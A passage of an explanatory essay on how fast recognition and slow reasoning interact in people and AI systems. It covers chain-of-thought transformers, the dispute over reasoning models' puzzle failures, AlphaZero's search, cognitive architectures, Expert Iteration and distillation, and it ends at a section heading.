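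The proof compares the transformer with a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The machine works through a problem one small step at a time, and a transformer can imitate each step by writing one token. If TIME(*t*) stands for the problems a Turing machine can solve in about *t* steps, and CoT(*t*) for those a transformer can solve by writing *t* tokens, then, ignoring logarithmic factors,

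TIME(*t*) ⊆ CoT(*t*) ⊆ TIME(*t*² + *n*²).

The left side means that *t* tokens are enough to do the work of *t* machine steps, and the right side means that they can't do vastly more. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey of such results, reports that essentially all known results still place transformers without a chain of thought in the first row. With a chain of unlimited length, transformers can simulate any Turing machine.

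These theorems concern what a network could compute with the right weights, which training may never find. The proof assumes an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified transformer. The limits on transformers without a chain depend on widely believed but unproved conjectures. Those limits apply as inputs grow without bound, so a large network may still solve a particular problem of fixed size in one pass. In practice, when He and colleagues gave the rotation task in words to Qwen3-32B, an openly available reasoning model, it got 62% right with 4 rotations and 29% with 8, even with its full chain of thought. It could in principle have solved them all by writing down each orientation.

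### Training a model to reason

A reasoning model starts as an ordinary language model that has learned to predict text. Developers then usually train it by reinforcement learning on problems with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. In one common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model writes several attempts at the same problem. A program gives each attempt *i* a reward *r*ᵢ, for example 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training algorithm then scores the attempt against the rest of the group:

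*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

If 2 of 8 attempts are correct, each correct one scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm makes the tokens in attempts with positive scores more likely and the tokens in the rest less likely. Over many problems, this favours habits that lead to right answers, such as trying another approach after a contradiction. The reward in this example depends only on the final answer, so it can also reinforce a chain of bad steps that happens to end in the right answer. This is one reason to ask whether written reasoning is faithful.

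It is unclear how much this training creates new ability and how much it makes existing ability more reliable. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts by pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right. Given the same total number of tokens, the two did about equally well on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Reasoning models did better on the 2024 papers of AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, and their lead was larger on the 2025 papers. The ordinary models may have done better on the older problems because they had seen them in training. The larger gap in 2025 is probably not due to harder problems, since people scored higher on that year's papers.

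He and colleagues made a more direct comparison by deleting a model's chain of thought before it answered. Replacing the chain with filler lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 82 percentage points on AIME 2024 and 69 on AIME 2025. On MATH-500, accuracy fell by 52 to 60 points for four models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Without the chain, these models still answered 13% to 33% of the problems correctly, and the largest did best. Some of the loss may come from the unfamiliar input, because the models had been trained to answer after a real chain. Astra's score of 77% on another set of competition problems also suggests that much larger models can do far more in a single pass.

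The same researchers also shuffled the chains. Reordering the sentences had almost no effect, while reordering the tokens did as much damage as deleting everything. The order of the reasoning may still matter, because the model had already done its reasoning before the sentences were shuffled and only had to find the one that stated the answer. When the researchers kept just the first half of each chain on AIME 2024, Qwen3-32B got 33% right, and the answer already appeared in 38% of those halves.

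### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, Shojaee and colleagues, a team at Apple, argued that reasoning models have limits that benchmarks like these conceal. They used four puzzles that they could make harder without changing the rules:

- In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of *n* disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
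- In Checker Jumping, *n* red and *n* blue checkers swap sides on a line, which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat. No actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks to match a target.

A program checked every move. On easy versions, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on versions of medium difficulty, and neither kind solved the hard ones. As the puzzles approached the difficulty where they failed completely, the reasoning models also began to write shorter chains of reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt didn't help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, made about 100 correct moves in Tower of Hanoi with 10 disks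 but could not solve River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. The team concluded that such models had not developed reasoning that generalises.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) blamed the experiment instead. His clearest objection was that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, yet the researchers had counted these cases as failures. He also estimated that a Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens, so a complete answer for 13 disks would exceed the 64,000-token limit. When he asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, they nearly always got it right.

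The first objection was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible cases in a revised version, along with Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. But these objections don't cover most of the collapse. Models usually failed River Crossing with three or more pairs, and Hanoi with around 8 disks, where the full answer takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen's suggestion that models stop early to avoid long answers can't be the whole explanation, because with 8 disks the first illegal move typically came around move 40 of 255. His program test is suggestive, but he ran few trials, and Tower of Hanoi is such a common programming exercise that the models may have remembered the code.

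A replication, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025), partly supported both sides. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had to give only a few Hanoi moves at a time, which removed the problem of length, but it still began to fail at around 8 disks. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, the model reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat for four. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where far fewer sequences of moves work.

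### Small errors over many steps

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, offer an explanation that fits the Hanoi results well. They separate planning, which means deciding on the steps, from execution, which means carrying them out. If a model gets each step right with probability *p* and never corrects a mistake, it completes *t* steps with probability *p*ᵗ. The length at which it succeeds half the time is

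*H* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*.

For *p* = 0.99 this is about 69 steps, and for *p* = 0.999 about 693. A model that makes each Hanoi move correctly 99.73% of the time would solve 92% of puzzles with 5 disks, 50% with 8, and 6% with 10. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so a small, constant error rate looks like a sudden collapse on a graph of accuracy against number of disks. This would also explain why giving the models the algorithm didn't help, since they already had a plan and were failing to carry it out.

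To test execution alone, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, told them which words to look up, and asked for a running total. Without a chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps in a single reply. DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning version, managed over 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, and GPT-5 more than 2,100. When the researchers planted mistakes in a model's earlier answers, ordinary models made more mistakes afterwards, and larger ones were no less affected. Reasoning models were mostly unaffected.

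On River Crossing with three pairs, the models seem to have had trouble finding a solution at all. Execution errors don't explain these failures, because a solution takes only 11 moves, which leaves little room for errors to build up.

Later models have not clearly settled the matter. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles. They still report collapses, with accuracy often falling by more than half beyond some level of difficulty. They expected true algorithmic reasoning to decline gradually, so they took an abrupt fall as a sign of pattern matching. But the formula they give for Hanoi, *p*ᵗ, produces an abrupt fall even when a model follows the right algorithm with occasional slips. The models tested are also older than Astra, so the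 study can't show where the newest systems fail.

More reasoning steps also mean more chances to make a mistake. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes work by Wu and colleagues in which accuracy rose and then fell as chains of thought grew longer, because errors accumulated. A good reasoner therefore has to be able to think for longer and also choose how long to think.

### How much a mind can simulate

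People also use slow reasoning to imagine how a situation will develop. Gary Klein, the psychologist who studied firefighters, estimated that these mental simulations usually involve no more than about three causal factors and six transitions between states. He suspected that working memory sets the limit.

Sotala retells one of his examples, in which a professor predicted what would happen when Poland moved from socialism to a market economy. He used three factors: inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange. He expected unemployment to start rising after about six months and to go from under 1% to perhaps 10%. His forecast was fairly accurate overall, but unemployment rose more slowly than he expected, probably because the government closed fewer unproductive plants than it had said it would. Less skilled experts named only two factors, did not simulate what would happen, and mostly relied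 on their political views.

Sotala argues that a machine with a larger working memory could do much better. It could include more factors and let them influence each other by explicit rules. After a wrong prediction, it could find the faulty part and change it, for instance by adding the government's caution to the Polish model. It could also investigate several questions at once while a main process kept track of the whole problem, whereas a human forecaster who stops to study one detail may lose sight of the rest.

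His evidence comes from the same forecasting tournament that he cites on the limits of prediction, the Good Judgment Project. Its best amateurs, the "superforecasters", also beat intelligence analysts who had access to classified data. The tournament scored each yes-or-no forecast with the Brier score,

*B* = 2(*f* − *o*)²,

where *f* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.5, and lower is better. After the first year, superforecasters averaged 0.25 and the other participants 0.37. These are the scores of someone who always gives the right outcome a probability of 65% and 57% respectively. By the end of the second year, the superforecasters had reached 0.07, equivalent to 81%. Working in teams improved scores by between 0.02 and 0.10.

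The superforecasters often considered many factors. One of them, asked whether Saudi Arabia would support cuts in oil production, weighed the country's financial reserves, its need to fund social spending, and its limited control over the price. He concluded that the answer "feels no-ish" and put that answer at 80%. Sotala takes this vague last step as a sign that even this forecaster couldn't fully simulate how the factors interact. Sotala also infers that large gains in accuracy don't require considering vastly more factors, since some superforecasters spent only a few hours a day on many questions.

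The tournament supports the modest claim that careful people can predict better by weighing more considerations. It is weaker evidence about simulations beyond human size, because the superforecasters had human working memories. Larger simulations also have more places for mistakes. Going from 3 factors to 30 raises the number of pairs that might interact from 3 to 435. Errors also accumulate over steps, as they do in long tasks. If each transition is right 90% of the time, a simulation with six transitions is entirely right 53% of the time, and one with 20 only 12%. A machine would need more reliable knowledge of each step, or regular checks against the world, to benefit from simulating further ahead.

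Enlarging working memory takes more than adding storage. Sotala notes that adding memory chips to a computer running a simulated brain would not enlarge the brain's working memory, which may depend on how well the brain separates relevant information from irrelevant. Language models have room for tens of thousands of tokens, but they still lose track of the disks in Tower of Hanoi, even though every earlier move is in the text. *The Deterministic Horizon* attributes such errors to limited attention capacity, which would mean that the models fail to use information they have already stored.

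## How fast recognition supplies candidates to slow reasoning

Slow reasoning works on ideas that fast recognition supplies. Before a person can multiply 17 by 24 in steps, they have to think of splitting 17 into 10 and 7, and that idea comes quickly and without effort. The professor who predicted Poland's transition had to think of inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange before he could reason about them. If the right idea never comes to mind, careful reasoning about the wrong ones may not help.

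In game-playing programs, the rule for passing candidates from the fast component to the slow one is simple enough to calculate with. Psychologists have to infer how this works in people from errors and response times, and they disagree about it.

### Two accounts of the human case

The main dispute is whether the fast answer comes first, as in the default-interventionist account, or whether fast and slow processing run in parallel and compete, as Sloman proposed. *On the resolution of conflict in dual process theories of reasoning* (2007) adds a third possibility, that people decide at the start whether intuition or analysis will control the answer. One simple probability model fits all three, so we can't distinguish them by counting how often people give each answer.

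In *When fast logic meets slow belief*, Trippas, Thompson and Handley (2016) asked students to judge whether conclusions were valid on half the trials and whether they were believable on the other half. Some conclusions were valid but hard to believe. For example, if happy children cry and a certain child is happy, it follows that the child cries. When logic and belief disagreed, accuracy fell from 93% to 63% for judgments of belief and from 97% to 73% for judgments of validity, so logic disturbed judgments of belief slightly more than belief disturbed judgments of validity. This counts against the view that belief supplies a quick default and logic comes later, because logic should then hardly disturb judgments of belief. With a harder form of argument (if *p* then *q*; not *q*; so not *p*), the two effects did not reliably differ.

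Trippas and colleagues favour a parallel model in which the simpler judgment finishes first. The evidence is modest, since the analysis covered 43 students and response times showed no such asymmetry. A defender of the default account could also argue that an inference this easy has become a Type 1 process, so logic supplied the default here.

Other experimenters ask people for a quick first answer and then let them reconsider. According to *Single-Heuristic Reasoning* (2023), the vast majority of analytic final answers in these experiments were already the person's first answer. Findings like this led to the hybrid models outlined in *Exploring Logical Intuition in Base-Rate Problems Using the Instructional Manipulation Paradigm*. In these models, Type 1 processing produces several intuitions, some of them logical, and their relative strength determines the response.

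The logical intuitions may be less logical than they look. *Conflict detection with invalid inferences: All heuristics, no logic* (Kosourikhina and Handley, 2025) discusses the argument that roses are flowers because all flowers need water and roses need water. People regularly accept this argument, though the same reasoning would imply that humans are flowers. *When Type 2 Processing Misfires* (2022) raises a similar doubt about problems that give the share of each group in a population. Many people who seem to use these figures properly may also rely on irrelevant statistics, perhaps because an extreme percentage draws their attention.

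These accounts differ on timing and on how good the first ideas are, but none of them gives Type 2 processing its own source of ideas. The hybrid models, which have several candidates of different strengths, are the most similar to how AlphaZero works.

### AlphaZero's search

The AI company DeepMind built AlphaZero to learn shogi (Japanese chess) and Go as well as chess. Its neural network is the fast component. In one forward pass, the network gives each legal move a probability, known as its prior, and gives the position a value between −1 for a certain loss and +1 for a certain win. The slow component is Monte Carlo tree search, which uses these numbers to build a tree of possible continuations. It works in repeated simulations, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe for AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor that played only Go:

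1. The simulation starts from the current position and follows moves already in the tree. At each position it chooses the move with the highest

   *Q* + *cP*√*N* / (1 + *n*).

Here *P* is the move's prior, *N* the number of visits to the position so far, and *n* the number of visits to the move. *Q* is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through the move, and the constant *c* sets how much the search explores.
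2. When the simulation reaches a position outside the tree, the network evaluates it in one pass. The legal moves from that position join the tree with their priors, and each starts with *n* = 0 and *Q* = 0.
3. The search includes the new value in the average for every move on the path and adds one to each move's visit count.

In training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations before each move. For its strongest play it then took the most visited move. (The developers also trained the network to predict the results of the search.)

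At first the formula favours moves with high priors. As the search visits a move more often, the move's bonus shrinks and *Q* counts for more. Favouring high-prior moves greatly reduces the work. A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so searching every sequence of six moves would mean examining 729 million (30⁶) sequences. If the network narrows each choice to three plausible moves, only 729 (3⁶) remain.

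### How long an overlooked move waits

The saving has a price when the network gives a good move a low prior. Suppose the best-looking move has a value of 0.5, which in a game without draws means a 75% chance of winning, and has received nearly all the visits, so its own bonus is close to zero. An untried move has *Q* = 0 and *n* = 0. With *c* = 1 and a prior of *p*, its score is *p*√*N*. The search therefore first tries it when *p*√*N* exceeds 0.5, or after about

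*N* = (0.5/*p*)²

visits. That is 25 visits for a prior of 0.1, about 2,500 for 0.01 and about 250,000 for 0.001. Each tenfold drop in the prior makes the wait a hundred times longer. With 1,600 simulations, the search would never try a move with a prior below about 1.25%.

A single visit may not be enough either. Suppose the overlooked move is a sacrifice whose benefit comes much later, and the network values the resulting position at only 0.1. With a prior of 0.01, the move gets its second visit after about 6,400 visits to the parent position and its tenth after about 160,000. The search can't establish that the sacrifice works until it has followed the line far enough for the network's evaluation to reflect the benefit.

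A move's low prior matters much less when the network's top-ranked move turns out badly. If the top-ranked move's value falls clearly below zero, any untried move soon outscores it, however low its prior. Search therefore corrects the network well when the top-ranked move fails, but slowly when that move is decent and a better one exists. People seem to have a similar weakness. Klein's lieutenant reconsidered because the water wasn't working, but most people see nothing wrong with the bat-and-ball answer of 10 cents.

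Developers can guard against oversights by giving every move some chance of being tried. During AlphaGo Zero's self-play, a quarter of the prior at the current position came from random noise for this purpose. Spreading that quarter evenly over 250 legal moves would guarantee each a prior of at least 0.1%, but by the formula, such a move could still go untried for 250,000 visits. The actual noise favoured a few moves at random. It also applied only to the current position, although good moves can be overlooked anywhere in the tree. At a position that the search has visited 1,000 times, a move needs a prior of about 1.6% to be tried at all.

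### Strong recognition, strong search, or both

AlphaGo Zero's network was very strong even without search. Silver and colleagues rated it at 3,055 Elo when it simply played the move with the highest prior probability. That was slightly below the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, an earlier program that used search and had beaten the European champion. With five seconds of search per move, AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. By the Elo formula, the network alone should score about one point in 200,000 games against the version with search, though nobody has tested this over that many games.

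A modest amount of search can make a Go program much stronger. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), KataGo, another Go program, is about as strong as a weak professional without search. Eight simulations per move add about 325 rating points, enough to place it among the top 500 human players. With 512 simulations, the estimated gain is 1,762 points, which puts KataGo more than 600 points above the best human. Each doubling of the number of simulations adds roughly the same number of points. The kind of search seems to matter less. In *Policy Gradient Search* (2019), all the search methods clearly beat the network alone, while most differences between them were smaller.

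The chess program Stockfish had the opposite design when AlphaZero played it in 2017. It evaluated positions with a weighted sum of hand-written features, such as material and king safety, and examined about 70 million positions per second, compared with AlphaZero's 80,000. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) reports that AlphaZero won 28 of 100 games, drew 72 and lost none. The paper attributes this to the network's ability to direct the search towards promising moves, and calls the approach arguably more "human-like". The programs ran on different hardware, so the match doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of recognition. Programs like Stockfish had also been beating the best human players for two decades, which shows that strong slow reasoning can succeed even with crude recognition.

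AlphaZero used the same search algorithm for chess, shogi and Go, but it needed a separately trained network for each. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for shogi can't play Go well. AlphaZero's expertise was in its fast network rather than its slow, general-purpose search. Similarly, a chess master uses the same working memory for every subject but has useful chunks only for chess.

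### Trading training for search

Developers with a fixed amount of computation can use it to train the network or to search longer at each move. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this trade-off in Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. He trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, then varied how much they searched during play. On the 9×9 board, each tenfold increase in training computation cut the computation needed during play by a factor of about fifteen at the same playing strength, until the search had shrunk to a single position.

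At that rate, a network of the same size would need about 200 times as much training to play as well when searching one position as it did when searching 512. Whether that saves compute overall depends on how often the network will be used. If training takes *T* units of compute and search takes *s* units per move, ten times as much training adds 9*T* and saves 14*s*/15 on each move, so it reduces total compute after about 9.6*T*/*s* moves. A developer should therefore train more if people will ask a question millions of times, and use more search if the question matters only once.

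Jones had expected computation during play to be much more effective than computation during training, because a search has to solve only the current position, while training has to improve play across all positions. He came to think that this difference explains why the two trade off as they do. His result supports the idea that better recognition can replace some slow reasoning. But training can cover Hex on a small board thoroughly, and his best networks played about as well as a perfect player. For questions unlike anything in the training data, replacing the same amount of reasoning could take much more training, because extra training on familiar questions may not help with them.

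### Proposers and checkers

Search in a game gradually refines its estimates. Many other systems use a simpler arrangement in which the fast component proposes complete answers and a checker accepts or rejects each one. If a proposer is right 1% of the time and makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one is right is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

With a perfect checker, the system succeeds 63% of the time even though only 1% of its proposals are right. Suppose instead that the checker accepts every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 proposals, it would accept all 100 right answers and 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so only 17% of the accepted answers would be right. More attempts would produce more accepted answers, but the same proportion would be right.

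| Proposer right | At least one right answer in 100 tries | Accepted answers that are right if 5% of wrong ones pass | Accepted answers that are right if 0.1% of wrong ones pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 0.2% | 9% |
| 1% | 63% | 17% | 91% |
| 10% | Over 99.9% | 69% | 99% |
| 50% | Almost 100% | 95% | 99.9% |

Improving either the proposer or the checker can make most accepted answers right. If the checker accepts 5% of wrong answers, raising the proposer's accuracy from 1% to 50% raises the share of accepted answers that are right from 17% to 95%. With the proposer still at 1%, reaching 90% would require a checker that accepts only about one wrong answer in 900.

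These figures assume that the attempts are independent, which may be far from true. If the proposer's 1% is an average over problems, and it always solves one problem in 100 and never solves the rest, a hundred attempts succeed on 1% of problems, not 63%. Checkers' errors can also be correlated. If two checkers each pass 5% of wrong answers independently, only 0.25% get past both, which would make 80% of the accepted answers right. But a second checker that passes the same wrong answers as the first adds nothing. A language model that checks its own answers is at particular risk, because whatever made an answer seem right when the model wrote it may make it seem right again.

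In mathematics, a formal proof checker such as Lean comes close to the perfect checker of the example. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of its logic. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, released in 2025, pairs a language model with Lean. The model writes candidate proofs and Lean accepts or rejects them, so a wrong attempt wastes only computing time. The model also learned to break hard theorems into smaller goals, which can reduce the number of attempts needed. If a proof needs five steps and the model has a 10% chance of finding each one, a complete attempt succeeds about once in 100,000 tries. If Lean can check each step separately, the model needs about 10 tries per step, or 50 in all. However, Lean can't check whether the formal statement expresses the theorem the mathematician had in mind.

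Few subjects allow candidate answers to be checked so reliably. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a test of abstract reasoning, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. A program can check a proposed rule against the examples, but a wrong rule may fit them all and fail on the new grid. In *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, Joffe and Eliasmith (2025) built an explicitly dual-process solver, in which intuition-like comparisons guide a search for rules. It scored 94.5% on a simplified version of the test but only 3.0% on the evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1, the original benchmark, where they put human performance at about 85%. They describe it as the most "cognitively plausible" solver yet. If so, a solver can closely resemble human cognition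 and still perform badly.

### Two proposals for general systems

Yann LeCun has proposed an architecture that combines fast and slow processing for machines that act in the world. His slides (LeCun, 2022) show six modules. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, a world model predicts future states, and a cost module computes how undesirable a state is. An actor searches for good actions, a short-term memory stores states and their costs, and a configurator adjusts the other modules for the task.

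LeCun's architecture has two modes, which VentureBeat's *Yann LeCun's vision for creating autonomous machines* traces to Kahneman. In Mode 1, according to a summary from Temple University, the actor computes an action or a short sequence of actions directly from the perceived state. In Mode 2, the actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the resulting states, and the cost module scores them. The actor then looks for a sequence with a lower total cost. LeCun (2023) describes this as reasoning by "energy minimization", where energy is roughly the quantity that a good plan minimizes.

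Mode 2 differs from AlphaZero in two ways that affect what it can find. First, it can adjust a plan gradually instead of choosing from a fixed list of moves, so it may reach plans that were not proposed at the start. The starting proposal still matters, because gradual improvement can stop at a plan that no small change improves, even when a very different plan would be much better. Second, AlphaZero started with the exact rules of each game, so it could always compute the position a move would lead to. LeCun's machine would have to learn its world model, so its slow reasoning would depend on predictions that may be wrong.

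In *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020), Yoshua Bengio and Anirudh Goyal propose giving neural networks inductive biases, which are built-in assumptions that make a learning system prefer some solutions to others. They want biases that suit deliberate reasoning, such as a preference for working with a few high-level variables at a time. Slow reasoning would then develop within the network instead of coming from a separate search program.

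Riedmiller (2025), in *Exploring the Computational Necessity of Dual Processes for Intelligence*, argues that intelligent behaviour requires both neural networks, which correspond to System 1, and symbolic programs, which correspond to System 2. It is easier to defend the need for some slow process than the claim that this process must be symbolic. A transformer that writes a chain of thought can in principle carry out any computation that a symbolic program can, so a neural network could also serve as the slow component. Symbolic programs still have a practical advantage, because they follow their rules exactly while language models occasionally make mistakes.

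### What better reasoning can repair

A more capable slow component can correct a bad ranking if the right candidate is somewhere on the list and the checks are reliable. It can also do without good recognition where it has enough computation to try every candidate. In both cases the amount of computation needed depends on the fast component, and it can grow faster than any plausible increase in speed. In chess, with about 30 legal moves per position, a computer a million times faster could search all sequences only about four moves deeper, because 30⁴ is 810,000. There is no convenient list of possible scientific theories or political strategies, as there is of legal chess moves, so a system working in those areas would have to rely even more on the candidates that recognition supplies.

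Longer search can also make some errors worse. Suppose a planner compares equally good plans using a world model whose errors are random, with a standard deviation of σ. On average, the plan that looks best among 10 will look about 1.5σ better than it is, and the one that looks best among 1,000 will look about 3.2σ better. The planner selects plans whose value its model overestimates, and a longer search finds larger overestimates. Statistical corrections can reduce the planner's confidence in the chosen plan, but only real-world tests can identify which plans the model has estimated wrongly.

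KataGo suggests that such misjudgments can survive extensive search. It is superhuman only when it searches, yet *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes opponents trained to beat it that succeeded against superhuman versions. Its search relies on the network to evaluate the position at the end of each line. If the network misjudges a whole class of positions, searching a few moves further may only lead to more positions of the same class. A much longer search would help once it reached positions where the outcome was plain.

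Slow reasoning can sometimes improve its inputs by changing what the fast component looks for. In VentureBeat's example of LeCun's configurator, a machine that needs to drive in a nail but has no hammer sets its perception to notice heavy, solid objects. A person can do something similar by ruling out their first idea and asking what else might work. In AlphaZero's formula, this is like setting the favourite's value below zero, which makes the search consider neglected moves almost at once. This takes little effort, and a more capable system could do it routinely. But the reasoner has to think of the right question, and even then the fast component can suggest only what it has learned to represent. If Klein's lieutenant had asked himself what else might explain the heat, he would probably have thought of a basement fire, but someone who had never heard of basements would not have.

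## How slow reasoning becomes fast recognition

With practice, people can recall more things quickly. A child who is new to addition works out 4 + 3 by counting, and a few years later just knows that it is 7. Engineers do something similar with machines through distillation, which trains a fast component to reproduce the results of a slower process. If the slow process then starts again from the improved fast component, the two can keep improving each other. AlphaZero became strong this way, and some researchers have proposed the same loop as a route to superhuman ability outside games.

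### How practice makes a skill automatic

Logan (1988), in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, explains the child's progress as a change from calculating to remembering:

1. The child starts with a general method, counting, which is slow but gives the right answer if the child applies it properly.
2. Each time the child solves 4 + 3, a separate record of the problem and its answer enters memory, whether or not the child is trying to memorise it.
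3. When 4 + 3 comes up again, counting and remembering run side by side, and the child gives whichever answer arrives first.
4. As the records pile up, one of them nearly always arrives before the counting ends, and the child stops counting.

More records mean faster answers because only the quickest retrieval matters, and the quickest of 100 is usually faster than the quickest of 10. This fits a regularity that psychologists have found in tasks from rolling cigars to proving geometry theorems. After *N* practice trials, the time a task takes is

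*RT* = *a* + *bN*^(−*c*),

where *a* is the shortest possible time, *b* is the most that practice can save, and *c* is the rate of learning. With *a* = 0.5 seconds, *b* = 4 seconds and *c* = 0.5, the first trial takes 4.5 seconds, the fourth 2.5 and the hundredth 0.9.

In Logan's theory, practice doesn't make the counting itself faster. It should therefore help only with the problems a person has practised, and he cites many experiments in which it did little for new items or new rules. Practice also helps only while the answers stay the same, so automatic habits can cause mistakes when the right answer changes. Logan's example is a driver who is deep in conversation on the way to a restaurant and ends up at the office.

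ACT-R, the architecture that psychologists built to match human data, learns rules instead of storing answers. In *Production Compilation*, Taatgen and Lee show how it could learn to add 1, 2 and 3, starting with three general rules. The first looks up the sum of the first two numbers in memory, the second looks up the sum of that result and the third number, and the third gives the answer. When two rules fire in a row, ACT-R merges them and writes the remembered fact into the new rule. After two mergers, it has a rule that gives the answer 6 whenever the task is to add 1, 2 and 3. The rule works for no other numbers, which Taatgen and Lee consider realistic because people don't learn a single step for adding any three numbers. A new rule starts with a low rating, and Laird (2022) explains in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* that it replaces the old pair only after ACT-R has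 learned it several times.

Soar needs to learn a rule only once, using a method called chunking, which has little to do with the chunks that chess masters see. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022) explains that when a substate produces a result, Soar traces back through the rules that led to it and picks out the facts they used from outside the substate. Those facts become the conditions of a new rule, and the result becomes its action. In the bat-and-ball example, the new rule would lead Soar to prefer the equation as soon as a similar problem appeared.

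The shortcut can only be as good as the reasoning it replaces. Soar's developers designed chunking to produce rules that are correct relative to the reasoning in the substate, so a mistake in that reasoning would pass into the rule. Taatgen and Lee describe a similar case in a simulated air traffic control task. A learner who once landed a DC-10 on the short runway may form the rule that DC-10s can land there, although this is allowed only in some weather.

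### Search and network in a loop

Practice also improves slow reasoning, because a player with better intuitions analyses better moves. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, took this idea from dual-process theory and turned it into an algorithm, Expert Iteration. Each round has four steps:

1. A neural network plays games against itself to generate positions.
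2. A tree search, guided by the network, looks for better moves in those positions.
3. Training adjusts the network to predict what the search preferred.
4. The search starts again with the better network as its guide.

"Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search" tests the two halves of its training loop separately in Hex, on a 9×9 board. First, a network was trained to imitate a plain tree search that ran 10,000 simulations per move. The network eventually won 87 of 162 games against that search, so a single pass through the network was about as good as 10,000 simulations. The network was then used to guide the search, and the combination won 97% of its games against the original search. Doubling the number of simulations in the original search would have produced a win rate of only 56%.

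Training the fast network to imitate the slow search had closed the gap between them, and using the network to guide the search then made the search stronger than the network again. Over the full training run, later networks comfortably beat the searches from earlier rounds. The final program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a version of the program that had won every Computer Olympiad Hex tournament since 2009. It won 59.3% when MoHex ran ten times as many simulations.

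Progress depends on how much the search improves on the network and how much of that improvement the network can learn. If search adds *g* rating points and training captures a fraction *k* of them, the network gains *kg* points each round, or 300 points when *g* = 400 and *k* = 0.75. The loop stalls if the search stops finding better moves or if the network is too small to learn them.

DeepMind independently developed the same loop for AlphaGo Zero, using about 100,000 times as much computation by Anthony and colleagues' estimate, and later used it for AlphaZero. The network learned to predict both which moves the search favoured and who won each game. Training can make the search try a good move sooner. In the earlier example, the search first tried a move with a prior of 1% after about 2,500 visits. If the move turns out well and training raises its prior to 20%, the search will try it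 after about six. *Policy Gradient Search* explains that a search learns nothing that carries over to other positions, but a network can generalise from what the search found to similar positions. Logan's account doesn't include this generalisation, since each memory helps with only one problem.

### Language models trained on checked reasoning

Reasoning models go through a similar loop when they train on problems whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, the 2025 system that writes proofs for Lean to check, learned partly this way. Its developers trained it on the proofs that Lean accepted, and the improved model then tried theorems that earlier versions had failed to prove.

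This training makes the model better at choosing its next step, but the model still has to write the steps, and accuracy fell sharply when He and colleagues deleted them. Making the whole answer fast takes further training. *System1-Arena* (2026) cites a 2024 method by Yu and colleagues that distils the results of long reasoning into models that answer directly. *System-1.5 Reasoning* (2025) keeps the intermediate steps but makes them internal instead of written. Final accuracy was significantly lower when the researchers first trained the model to drop its written steps in stages. *Program Distillation* (2026) goes furthest, turning a language model's ability at a task into an ordinary program that runs without the model.

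Fast models still can't do everything that slow ones can. *SO-Arena* (2026) compared GPT-6 Luna, its slow reference model, with models that answer at once. The fast models did about as well as Luna at commonsense knowledge, recognising emotions and ranking search results. On problems that need several steps of derivation, even the best openly available ones, with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters, were far behind. This suggests that multi-step derivation is the hardest kind of work to make fast, though the gap doesn't measure what distillation loses, because these models were not distilled from Luna.

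### A boundary that moves

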